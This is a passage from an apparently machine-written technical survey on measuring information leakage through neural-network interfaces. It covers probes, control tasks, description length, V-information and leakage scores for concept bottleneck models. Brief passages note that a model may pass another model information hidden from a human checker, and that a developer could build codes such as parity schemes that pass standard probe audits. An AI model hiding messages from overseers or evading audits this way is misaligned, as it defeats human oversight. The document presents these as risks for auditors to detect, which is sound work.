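The three probes perform almost equally well on real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't make the large probe more selective.

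Measuring selectivity also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe on the second contextual layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% compared with 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify. Since most words usually keep the same part of speech from one use to the next, the probe could score well there without any other grammatical information.

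Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Random tags also remove ambiguity, because the control task gives "love" the same tag whether it is used as a noun or a verb.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the random tags. In terms of mutual information, a representation T does contain them if it identifies the word, because each word has a fixed tag. So selectivity compares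 how easily a probe learns two properties, both of which may be fully present in T.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers now choose the random labels to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen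 2.5 7B.

An auditor could use the same idea to test whether a bird classifier's logits reveal who took a photograph. Some photographers may specialise in certain species, so a probe might identify them from the species alone. To account for this, the auditor shuffles the photographers' names among the photographs of each species and trains a new probe on the shuffled names. If the logits reveal nothing about the photographer beyond the species, the real names are equivalent to another random shuffle. The probe trained on the real names would then beat all the probes from 99 independent shuffles at most 1% of the time. If it does beat them all, that is strong evidence of a leak, though it doesn't show how many bits leak.

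### Description length

Accuracy ignores how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the representations and their tags, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the tags as cheaply as possible. They could use a probe to compress the tags, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe. Voita and Titov's "online" code gets around this:

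1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, which costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on that block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time.

The total is

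t₁ log₂ K + sum over later blocks of [−log₂ of the probability that the current probe gives the block]

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block. The code is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A second method, the variational code, has Alice send the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

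| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Online code: real tags | Online code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long. Accuracy was higher for random tags in eight of the ten probe designs tried on that layer, while the code was shorter for real tags in all ten. The variational code gave similar results. It also removed unneeded units during training, leaving much smaller probes for real tags than for random ones.

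Code length was also less sensitive to the random seed, which changed the ranking of the two contextual layers by accuracy but not by code length. Code length also separated a trained ELMo from one with random weights above the word vectors. In another part-of-speech test, probes on the first contextual layer scored 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

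The expected description length for n independent examples is at least n × H(Y|T), so the saving compared with n × H(Y) is at most n × I(T;Y) bits. The saving per example is therefore a lower bound on mutual information when the averages are exact. The bound is usually loose, because training the probe also adds to the description length.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes. Description length also depends on the training method and the amount of data, so an auditor can compare description lengths only if these are the same.

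### Allowing for what the reader already has

Researchers often judge a representation T by probing both it and a simpler baseline B, such as the word vectors, and subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. In V-information terms, the difference is I_V(T→Y) − I_V(B→Y). Hewitt and colleagues note that it can be negative even when T adds useful information. Suppose T identifies the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way. Most words have their usual part of speech, so T alone predicts it less well than the word itself does, even though T provides the information that the word lacks.

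Their alternative is conditional probing. One probe receives B and T together, and the other receives B with zeros in place of T. The difference in log loss estimates

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

T then gets credit for anything it adds to B, and no penalty for lacking what B already supplies.

In the toy bird table, the red-winged photographs have scores of 0.9 (species A) and 0.8 (species B), and the two plain ones, one from each species, both have 0.1. A logistic probe on the score alone gets about 0.003 bits about the species, because it can't separate 0.9 from 0.8 and also give an even chance at 0.1. The declared concept, whether the wings are red, gives 0 bits on its own, so subtracting one figure from the other makes the leak look close to zero. But a logistic probe that receives both the concept and the score can use the concept to shift its threshold to 0.85 for red-winged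 birds, and it gets the whole leak of 0.5 bits.

Conditional probing also changed the results for ELMo, but by less. Subtraction gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about broad parts of speech in its two contextual layers, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors faded. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends across layers.

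An auditor can set B to the declared concepts C and measure the usable information beyond them. Makonnen and colleagues' leakage estimate has this form. If it is treated as an estimate of V-information, it applies to a limited class of readers rather than every possible reader, but it can still be too high or too low.

### Usable information from limited data

V-information assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in the family, which may take far more data than a real reader has. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) therefore consider a reader that has seen only N labelled examples. The reader starts with prior beliefs about how T and Y are related and updates them with Bayes' rule. Bayesian mutual information is the reader's average log loss without T minus its average log loss with T, where both averages are over the true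 distribution.

This quantity can be negative, because seeing T can make a reader's predictions worse. Suppose Y and T are two independent fair coins, and a reader who has seen no data believes that they match two times in three. The reader's average loss in predicting Y is 1 bit without T and 1.085 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

As the dataset grows, and under some technical conditions, the measure approaches I(T;Y) if the reader's family of predictors contains the true relationship, and V-information otherwise. Description length has no such limit, because the total code keeps getting longer with more data.

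Pimentel and Cotterell plotted Bayesian mutual information against the number of training examples in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used trained networks in place of ideal Bayesian readers, whose updates are too hard to compute. For English parts of speech, random vectors, with one assigned to each word, slowly approached fastText as the number of examples grew. Theory predicts this because both kinds of vector identify the word. For English grammatical relations, BERT and two similar models gave negative values when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted the models' large vectors and predicted worse than the label frequencies alone. The smaller fastText vectors were already helpful with that few examples.

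In an audit, such a curve would show how much labelled data a reader needs to exploit a leak. A small company is less likely to extract a property that takes a million labelled scans than one that takes a hundred. But the curve applies only to readers with similar prior knowledge. Someone who already has a trained decoder, for example, needs no labelled data.

### The choice of V in an audit

Zero V-information shows only that the readers in V can't extract the information. Suppose T consists of 100 random bits, and an undeclared property Y is "yes" when an odd number of the bits in a secret set of 50 are 1. T determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic probe recovers exactly 0 bits, and so does any probe that reads only 49 of the 50 bits. But a receiver with the secret set built into its weights can compute Y easily.

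An auditor who suspects this kind of code can treat each labelled example as a linear equation and find the secret set from slightly more than 100 examples, but one who trains only standard probes will probably report no leak. Strong encryption would hide the information from both. A developer who knows which probes an auditor uses could therefore design an interface that passes the audit.

A larger probe does not always help. The best predictor in a larger family is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, but training may not find it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher than a linear probe on one transformer (0.969 compared with 0.961) but lower on another (0.525 compared with 0.560). An auditor should try several sizes.

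The auditor can also choose V, the family of allowed predictors, to match a specific reader. In Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, a linear layer takes the logits as input, so V-information for linear classifiers measures how much information about a property such a layer could extract from them. If outsiders can also obtain the logits, the auditor needs a broader family.

The reader may also be a person. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) compares how much information people and language models can use in the same text, using more than six million Etsy product listings. GPT-5-mini decided which products to select, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. After ChatGPT's release, listings held 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase.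 A study with human readers found little or no change.

The data are observational, so they can't establish why the listings changed. Frey and Ethayarajh also acknowledge that training a large model doesn't guarantee finding the best predictor in its family. Still, the result suggests a risk when one model writes messages to another and a person checks them, because the second model may be able to extract extra information from a message that looks normal to the person.

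Even with V fixed, an auditor has to decide how much usable information is acceptable. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns V-information into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, with a default tolerance of 0.01 bits. One test checks whether a feature accounts for all the usable information about a label. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text had 0.649 bits of usable information and a list of offensive words alone had 0.563. The difference of 0.086 bits fails the test at a tolerance of 0.01 bits but passes at 0.1 bits. If the test were applied to an interface, with the declared concepts as the feature, the same measurement could count as a leak or as a clean result, depending on the tolerance.

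### Information the next part uses

A successful probe shows that T contains information about a property, not that the next part of the network uses it. Suppose T has two components, a declared concept and the photographer's identity, and the classifier gives the identity zero weight. A probe can identify the photographer perfectly, but changing the identity component never changes the predicted species.

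To test whether the network uses a property, an auditor changes the part of T that carries it, keeps everything else fixed, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output changes. They can ablate T by removing its component along the direction that a linear probe reads, or replace part of T with the corresponding part from an input where the property differs. As a comparison, the auditor should also make a change of the same size in a random direction, because almost any large change may disturb the output.

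If the receiving part is a single linear layer, its weights show exactly what it can use. For example, if the layer turns 768 values into probabilities for 10 classes, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the 10 class scores, so at most nine directions in T can affect them. Changes in the other 759 or more directions have no effect, even if a probe can read information from them. The auditor can project T onto the directions that affect the probabilities and probe only the projection. This wouldn't narrow the search much for the bird classifier, because its linear layer turns 112 logits into scores for 200 species and may respond to changes in every direction.

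When the receiving part is more complicated, an intervention that doesn't change the output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property. Suppose T contains two copies of a yes-or-no property, coded as 1 and 0, and the next layer takes the larger of the two. Setting one copy to zero doesn't change the output, although the layer uses the property every time. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* makes the general point that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". After an ablation, the auditor can train a new probe on the altered values. If the new probe still predicts the property, the ablation left some of the information in place, and the unchanged output doesn't show that the network can work without that information.

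An intervention can also make a network appear to use information that it doesn't use. If older patients in a dataset more often have a certain disease, the direction that predicts age may also carry information about the disease. Removing that direction could change the diagnosis even if the network never uses age. Ablation may also produce values of T that never occur in normal operation, and the network's response to them is weak evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Taking replacement values from real inputs that match on the declared concepts reduces both problems, but the inputs may still differ in other ways.

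The developer's claim determines whether an auditor needs evidence that information is present or evidence that the network uses it. If the developer claims that a diagnosis doesn't depend on a patient's sex, the claim is about use, and interventions can test it. But if the claim is that stored activations don't reveal a patient's sex, it doesn't matter whether the diagnostic network uses that information, because anyone with access to the activations can train their own reader to look for it.

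## Measuring leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is supposed to pass its label classifier no information about the input except which named concepts are present. Several research groups have built scores to test this claim. The scores measure only a few bits at a time, which can be estimated from samples of ordinary size, but each score misses some kinds of leak.

### How a soft concept value comes to carry the label

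Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare three kinds of model. A hard model passes a 0 or a 1 for each concept, and its concept network and label classifier train separately on true data. A soft model passes probabilities, and a logit model passes unbounded scores. The soft and logit models train both parts together on one loss:

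λ × (concept loss) + (label loss)

The larger λ is, the more the concepts count.

Suppose the label is 1 whenever at least one of two concepts is present. On an input with label 1, a higher value of T₁ makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, so raising it lowers the label loss even if the first concept is absent. The concept loss pushes the value back down with a force that depends on λ, and T₁ settles somewhere in between. With four equally likely inputs, the result might look like this:

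| Concept C₁ | Concept C₂ | Label Y | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Rounding at 0.5 gives the right concepts every time, but T₁ alone now determines the label. Parisini and colleagues saw this in models they trained on the same "or" rule. With λ = 1, the values for the first concept already varied with the label and with the other concept. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

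Such a model can mislead someone who tries to correct it. The classifier may have learned to predict 1 whenever T₁ is above 0.25. If a user replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, the second row's T₁ drops from 0.4 to 0 and the prediction becomes wrong. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't record, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in its value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

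They tested several causes of leakage. Removing some of the concepts the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear classifier when the label depends non-linearly on the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, which was higher for logit models than for soft ones. Above a λ of about 10, models sometimes failed to learn the label or leaked more again.

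A hard, independently trained model avoids this for three reasons. Its concept network is trained without the label, so nothing rewards it for encoding extra label information. Rounding its outputs to 0 or 1 erases the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. The label classifier is trained on the true concepts, so it can't learn a hidden code.

Parisini and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that hard models have no leakage by definition. If a detector misses red wings only in poor light, its mistakes carry information about the light, so I(X;T|C) is above zero. The classifier hasn't learned to use this information, but one trained on the predicted values could. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage, though weaker, in models with hard concepts.

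### The CTL and ICL scores

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues asks how much more a passed value reveals about the label than the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Tᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

In the table, H(Y) is 0.81 bits. The true concept C₁ carries 0.31 bits about the label and T₁ carries all 0.81, so CTL₁ is 0.62. T₂ adds nothing to C₂, so CTL₂ is 0. The whole model's score is the average over concepts, 0.31.

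The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Tᵢ;Tⱼ)/√(H(Tᵢ)H(Tⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

C₁ and C₂ share no information, but T₁ reveals C₂ whenever the first concept is absent, so T₁ and T₂ share 0.5 bits. With H(T₁) = 1.5 and H(T₂) = 1, ICL₁₂ is 0.41. The model's score is the average over all pairs.

If its mutual information terms are exact, CTL gives a lower bound on a leak. Knowing both Cᵢ and Tᵢ reveals at least as much about the label as knowing Tᵢ alone, so

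I(Cᵢ;Y) + I(Tᵢ;Y|Cᵢ) ≥ I(Tᵢ;Y)

and therefore I(Tᵢ;Y|Cᵢ) is at least CTLᵢ × H(Y). The bound can be loose. A value that loses as much information about the label by blurring its own concept as it gains from elsewhere has a CTL of zero.

Dividing by the entropies keeps ICL between 0 and 1 for discrete values, but the entropy of a continuous soft value can be negative and depends on the value's units. The formula can therefore give a meaningless result for models with soft values, which are the ones that need testing. An auditor should check how the software computes these entropies before comparing ICL across models.

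### Tests against interventions

To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with another sign of leakage, the intervention score. This is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own classifier when it receives the true concepts. In the "or" example, the intervention score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. It is zero for a successfully trained hard model, because that model's classifier learned from the true concepts.

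They then looked for pairs of models that are indistinguishable by ordinary accuracy. The three datasets below are synthetic. One contains tables of numbers, and the other two, dSprites and 3dshapes, contain images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Tables | logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
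| dSprites | logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models look perfect, but the second model's classifier loses 67 points of accuracy when given the correct concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in each pair, where a model counted as leakier only if one score was higher with statistical confidence and the other was also higher or indistinguishable.

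The main rival was the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which uses probes. For every pair of concepts, a small network tries to predict the true concept Cⱼ from Tᵢ, and another tries to predict it from the true Cᵢ. The score combines the differences between their AUCs (the same ranking measure as AUROC):

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum over i and j of [AUC(Tᵢ→Cⱼ) − AUC(Cᵢ→Cⱼ)]²)

where k is the number of concepts. The probes gave different results each time they were trained, and the resulting confidence intervals were too wide to separate the models in any of the three pairs. OIS was also well above zero for hard models, often as high as for the leaky models in the table. The squares in the formula offer one explanation, since random errors in either direction raise the score and can't cancel.

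CTL and ICL were close to zero for hard models on every dataset. This is reassuring, but the formulas make low scores easy to get. A hard prediction with a few mistakes usually reveals less about the label than the true concept does, and the max(0, …) turns the negative difference into zero.

The last test correlated each leakage score with the intervention score across soft and logit models trained with many values of λ. "Low" and "high" describe how strongly the true concepts are related to one another.

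| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tables, high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beat OIS in all eight settings, and its correlation was statistically significant in each. Parisini and colleagues write that ICL also beat OIS throughout, but by their figures it was slightly behind in three. CTL did worst on the skin lesions, the only medical data in the test. Its correlation there was 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in intervention scores.

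Intervention performance is also an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor intervention result proves leakage, but a good one doesn't rule it out. The correlations therefore show that CTL tracks leaks that disrupt corrections, but give little evidence about whether it tracks other leaks.

### Why estimation is feasible here

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information with KSG, the nearest-neighbour method that failed badly on wide layers. CTL avoids the conditions where KSG does worst, because each Tᵢ is a single number and the label has little entropy. I(Tᵢ;Y) can't exceed H(Y), which is at most 7.6 bits for 200 bird species and at most 1 bit for a lesion that is either benign or malignant. Their bird test set has about 5,900 photographs, and for that many samples McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits a guaranteed lower bound to about 32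 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out measuring 7.6 bits.

KSG still doesn't guarantee that its estimates are accurate. The test set has only about 29 photographs per species, and the published error bars come from repeated runs, so they can't show an error that every run shares. An auditor who needs a proven figure could sort each Tᵢ into a few fixed cells and use the confidence intervals of Stefani and colleagues. This would work far better for a yes-or-no label than for 200 species.

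The argument from low label entropy doesn't cover ICL. Two soft values are both continuous, so if one nearly determines the other, their mutual information can be very large or infinite. KSG would then underestimate it.

### Leaks that no single value carries

CTL examines one value at a time and ICL examines two, so information that exists only in a combination can escape both. Suppose the label is a fair coin, unrelated to either of two declared concepts. The model passes 0.9 or 0.8 when a concept is present and 0.2 or 0.1 when it is absent. For T₁, it picks the higher of the two options when some irrelevant detail of the image, r, equals 1. For T₂, it picks the higher option when exactly one of r and Y equals 1. With both concepts present, the values are:

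| Label Y | Detail r | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If r is also a fair coin, T₁ and T₂ are each independent of the label, and they are independent of each other. CTL and ICL are therefore exactly zero, and concept accuracy is 100%. But the label is 0 when both values come from the same position in their pairs and 1 when they don't, so T₁ and T₂ together determine the label.

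A classifier needs hidden layers to read this parity code. Parisini and colleagues used a classifier with hidden layers for their image models, except when they were testing the effect of a linear one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a code, so the example matters most where a developer has a motive to hide something.

Averaging can also hide a leak. If one of the 112 logits completely revealed the bird's species, the model's average CTL would rise by less than 0.01. The leak would show up in the scores for individual concepts, which Parisini and colleagues recommend checking before trusting a correction to any one concept.

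The Niche Impurity Score, an earlier attempt to detect joint information, tests whether a group of passed values can predict a concept that none of them is supposed to represent. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, it was high for hard models, and in pairs of models with equal accuracy it tended to be lower for the leakier model. It would also miss the parity code, because that code carries information about the label rather than another concept.

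Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y;T|C), covers the whole list of values at once. In the parity example its true value is 1 bit. But the estimate depends on the two classifiers used to approximate the entropies, and the one that takes T as input has to learn the code.

To see how much the choice of classifier matters, Makonnen and colleagues built synthetic data with five labels and an adjustable leak. Some input features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the passed values and helped to determine the label. The more features the concepts covered, the less there was to leak, so the estimates should have fallen. They tried 30 leakage levels with 500 to 10,000 samples and three kinds of classifier, all with calibrated probabilities:

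- XGBoost, which adds small decision trees one after another, showed the clearest decline and rarely gave negative estimates.
- A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise, but became erratic with more noise and more concepts.
- A random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, often gave negative estimates. With high noise or few samples, its results hardly changed with the size of the leak.

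An auditor who chose the random forest could therefore report no leak on data where XGBoost finds one. The test also checks only whether the estimates change in the right direction. Makonnen and colleagues didn't compare them with true values in bits, so even XGBoost's estimates could be consistently too high or too low.

Their measure also captures something different from CTL. In the "or" example, CTL is 0.31, but I(Y;T|C) is zero because the true concepts already determine the label. T₁ misrepresents its own concept, but the full set of values adds no information about the label beyond what the declared concepts provide. The concepts also determine the label in the bird data if every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A classifier that Parisini and colleagues trained on those labels reached 100% accuracy, so I(Y;T|C) must be close to zero for any model.

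These scores cover only the label and the concepts, so a set of values that identified the patient or the photographer could pass every test. An auditor who suspects that a particular property is leaking can put it in place of Y in either formula.

### Scores computed in the wrong place

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from images of fictional robots. A known rule sorts the robots into two types by their body parts. In one version, the concept list leaves out whether the feet are pointed or flat and instead names six specific foot types, although the test images contain ten. They computed CTL and ICL for one trained model of each of four architectures: a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM); a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes a vector for each concept; a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM); and an energy-based CBM (ECBM).

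They also ran a simpler test on ten models of each kind. For selected robots, they replaced the detector's output with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. The replacement changes no concept, so any loss of accuracy must come from something else it removed.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
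| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM has almost no leakage as measured by CTL and ICL. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from its concepts, unless someone intervenes. The concept values have little leakage because the label predictor doesn't use them. Here T is the image encoding, and a score computed on the concept values doesn't measure the information in it.

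The standard model shows the opposite problem. Its label classifier was trained on true concepts and did no worse when it received rounded answers, but its CTL is above zero. The detector's probabilities evidently contain label information that the classifier doesn't need. For instance, a detector for one type of pointed foot might give a higher probability to an unfamiliar pointed foot than to a flat one. CTL includes this information, but the replacement test doesn't because it measures only what the classifier uses.

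The replacement test needs no estimate of mutual information, and it would detect the parity code, since rounding destroys that code. It can also give false positives. A probability of 0.55 reflects the detector's uncertainty, which the classifier can legitimately use, and rounding removes that information along with any hidden code.

The test was most revealing when software had labelled the concepts. For these concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the standard CBM with a "label-free" one, which needs no human annotations. With labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the label-free CBM lost 14.7 points when it received the correct concept values and 11.3 when it received its own. With concepts written by a language model, it lost 7.8 points either way. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on information in the detector's output beyond the concept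 values, and that any correction removes it.

Scores for a CEM's displayed probabilities can also mislead. Parisini and colleagues found that as they increased concept supervision, CTL and ICL for those probabilities fell, while the vectors passed to the classifier contained more information about other concepts. They couldn't compute CTL for these 16-dimensional vectors because KSG's error changes with dimension. Subtracting an estimate for a one-dimensional concept from an estimate for a 16-dimensional vector would mix the leakage with the difference in error. They instead compared I(Tᵢ;Y)/H(Y) between models, which can rank CEMs but can't show how much any of them leaks.

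### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the design of these models, because the concept loss never penalises it. They also argue that leakage causes problems for interventions. To correct a concept by hand, one needs to know which value of Tᵢ means "present". In a logit model, complete certainty corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores instead. If Tᵢ also carries other information, no single value means "present", and setting Tᵢ by hand overwrites that other information.

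The remedy adds noise to each component and penalises its squared distance from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This discourages the component from varying for any other reason.

The claim in the title of Almudévar and colleagues' paper doesn't hold for hard models, which they describe as imposing a makeshift bottleneck. It is correct for soft models but is weak evidence of harm. With continuous inputs and no noise, even a harmless smooth variation makes I(Tᵢ;X|Cᵢ) infinite, so a soft model fails their condition whether or not anyone could use the leaked information. Adding noise makes the condition a meaningful test. Still, experiments by Parisini and colleagues support the claim about soft models, because heavier concept supervision reduced the leakage but never removed it.

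### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists make some leakage necessary. To support this view, he trained two models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One was an independently trained model that leaks very little. The other was a hybrid with 500 extra activations that were not trained to match any concept. Its training added a penalty for label errors made when all the concepts are set to their true values.

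| | Independent model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid also responded better to corrections. He then compared the linear classifiers' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the independent model's five. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too. He considers many claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable because they lack a measurable definition of interpretability.

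The accuracy figures are strong evidence that leakage can be useful. The benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues partly supports this. On the robots with the incomplete concept list, the leaky CEM was right 85.8% of the time and the standard model 77.6%. Correcting every concept raised these scores to 87.6% and 85.7%. But none of the four bottleneck architectures beat an ordinary network, which scored 88%. The CEM's vectors did encode the missing foot shape, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar types were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the CEM's own label predictor made little use of the information.

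The evidence on interpretability is weaker. The largest weights show which concepts the hybrid relies on most, but not how much the 500 other activations contribute together. The hybrid must be right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the independent model is wrong. The two models predict concepts almost equally well, so the extra activations are the obvious reason. An explanation in terms of 22 concepts therefore omits what probably decided the answer for those photographs.

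Good responses to corrections don't rule out leakage either. During training, a CEM receives random corrections, each selecting the vector that matches the true concept. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the matching vectors carried more label information than the others, a pattern they call alignment leakage. A correction can then improve the prediction by adding more leaked information, even if the model makes little use of the concept itself.

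Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. He doesn't try to refute the concern that leakage lets models learn shortcuts that damage fairness and privacy, but he regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. He defends only what he calls benign leakage, which must meet two conditions. The part of the passed values that a correction changes must hold what the corrected concept contributes to the label, and the rest must hold all the label information that the concepts lack.

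Both conditions concern the label, and neither limits what other information may cross. A medical model that also passed on the patient's identity could satisfy both, so showing that a leak is benign in this sense doesn't show that the values are safe to share.

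## Setting an upper limit on what crosses

A failed decoder, a weak probe or a leakage score of zero can't show that little information crosses an interface. To set an upper limit, an auditor needs a fact that samples can't supply, such as how many values T can take. That count alone limits a 20-token message to 312 bits. With 10,000 sample messages and a good model of them, the limit on the average transfer might fall to about 65 bits.

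### Why samples alone give no limit

Suppose an auditor records N messages and finds them all identical. The interface may be passing no information, but it could also send something different for one input in every 2N, which N random inputs would miss about 61% of the time. If messages can have any length, the rare ones can copy any number of bits from the input. With N = 10,000, rare messages of 10 million bits each, about the size of a photo file, would raise the average transfer to 500 bits per message.

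Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit from samples, and the limit is wrong at most 1% of the time, whatever the distribution. Given N identical messages, it has to report some limit, perhaps 5 bits. But an interface whose rare messages raise the true value to 6 bits would produce the same N identical messages 61% of the time. The 5-bit limit would be wrong in all of those cases, which is far more than the 1% allowed. The same argument rules out any finite limit.

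*Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to prove that entropy can't be estimated reliably even when its maximum is known. Suppose the auditor knows that the entropy is at most 500 bits, and an estimator reports e bits when all the messages are identical. If the interface is silent, the error is e. If it has rare messages that bring the entropy to 500 bits, the error is 500 − e in 61% of samples. Whatever e is, the average error in one of the two cases is at least 188 bits. Collecting more messages doesn't help, because the rare ones could be rarer still.

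The entropy of the observed frequencies approaches the true entropy as the sample grows, if the true entropy is finite. *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results* (2017) describes this result but adds that the worst-case error at any fixed sample size is unbounded. An auditor therefore can't tell when the sample is large enough.

Ordinary averages have the same problem. Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that no distribution-free method can give a finite confidence interval for the mean of a quantity with no upper or lower limit, a result that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that a small probability of an extreme value can greatly change the mean while hardly affecting the sample. Limiting the possible values in that direction removes the obstacle. To set an upper limit on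 information, the auditor therefore needs a cap on the number of bits a single message can carry.

### Counting the possible values

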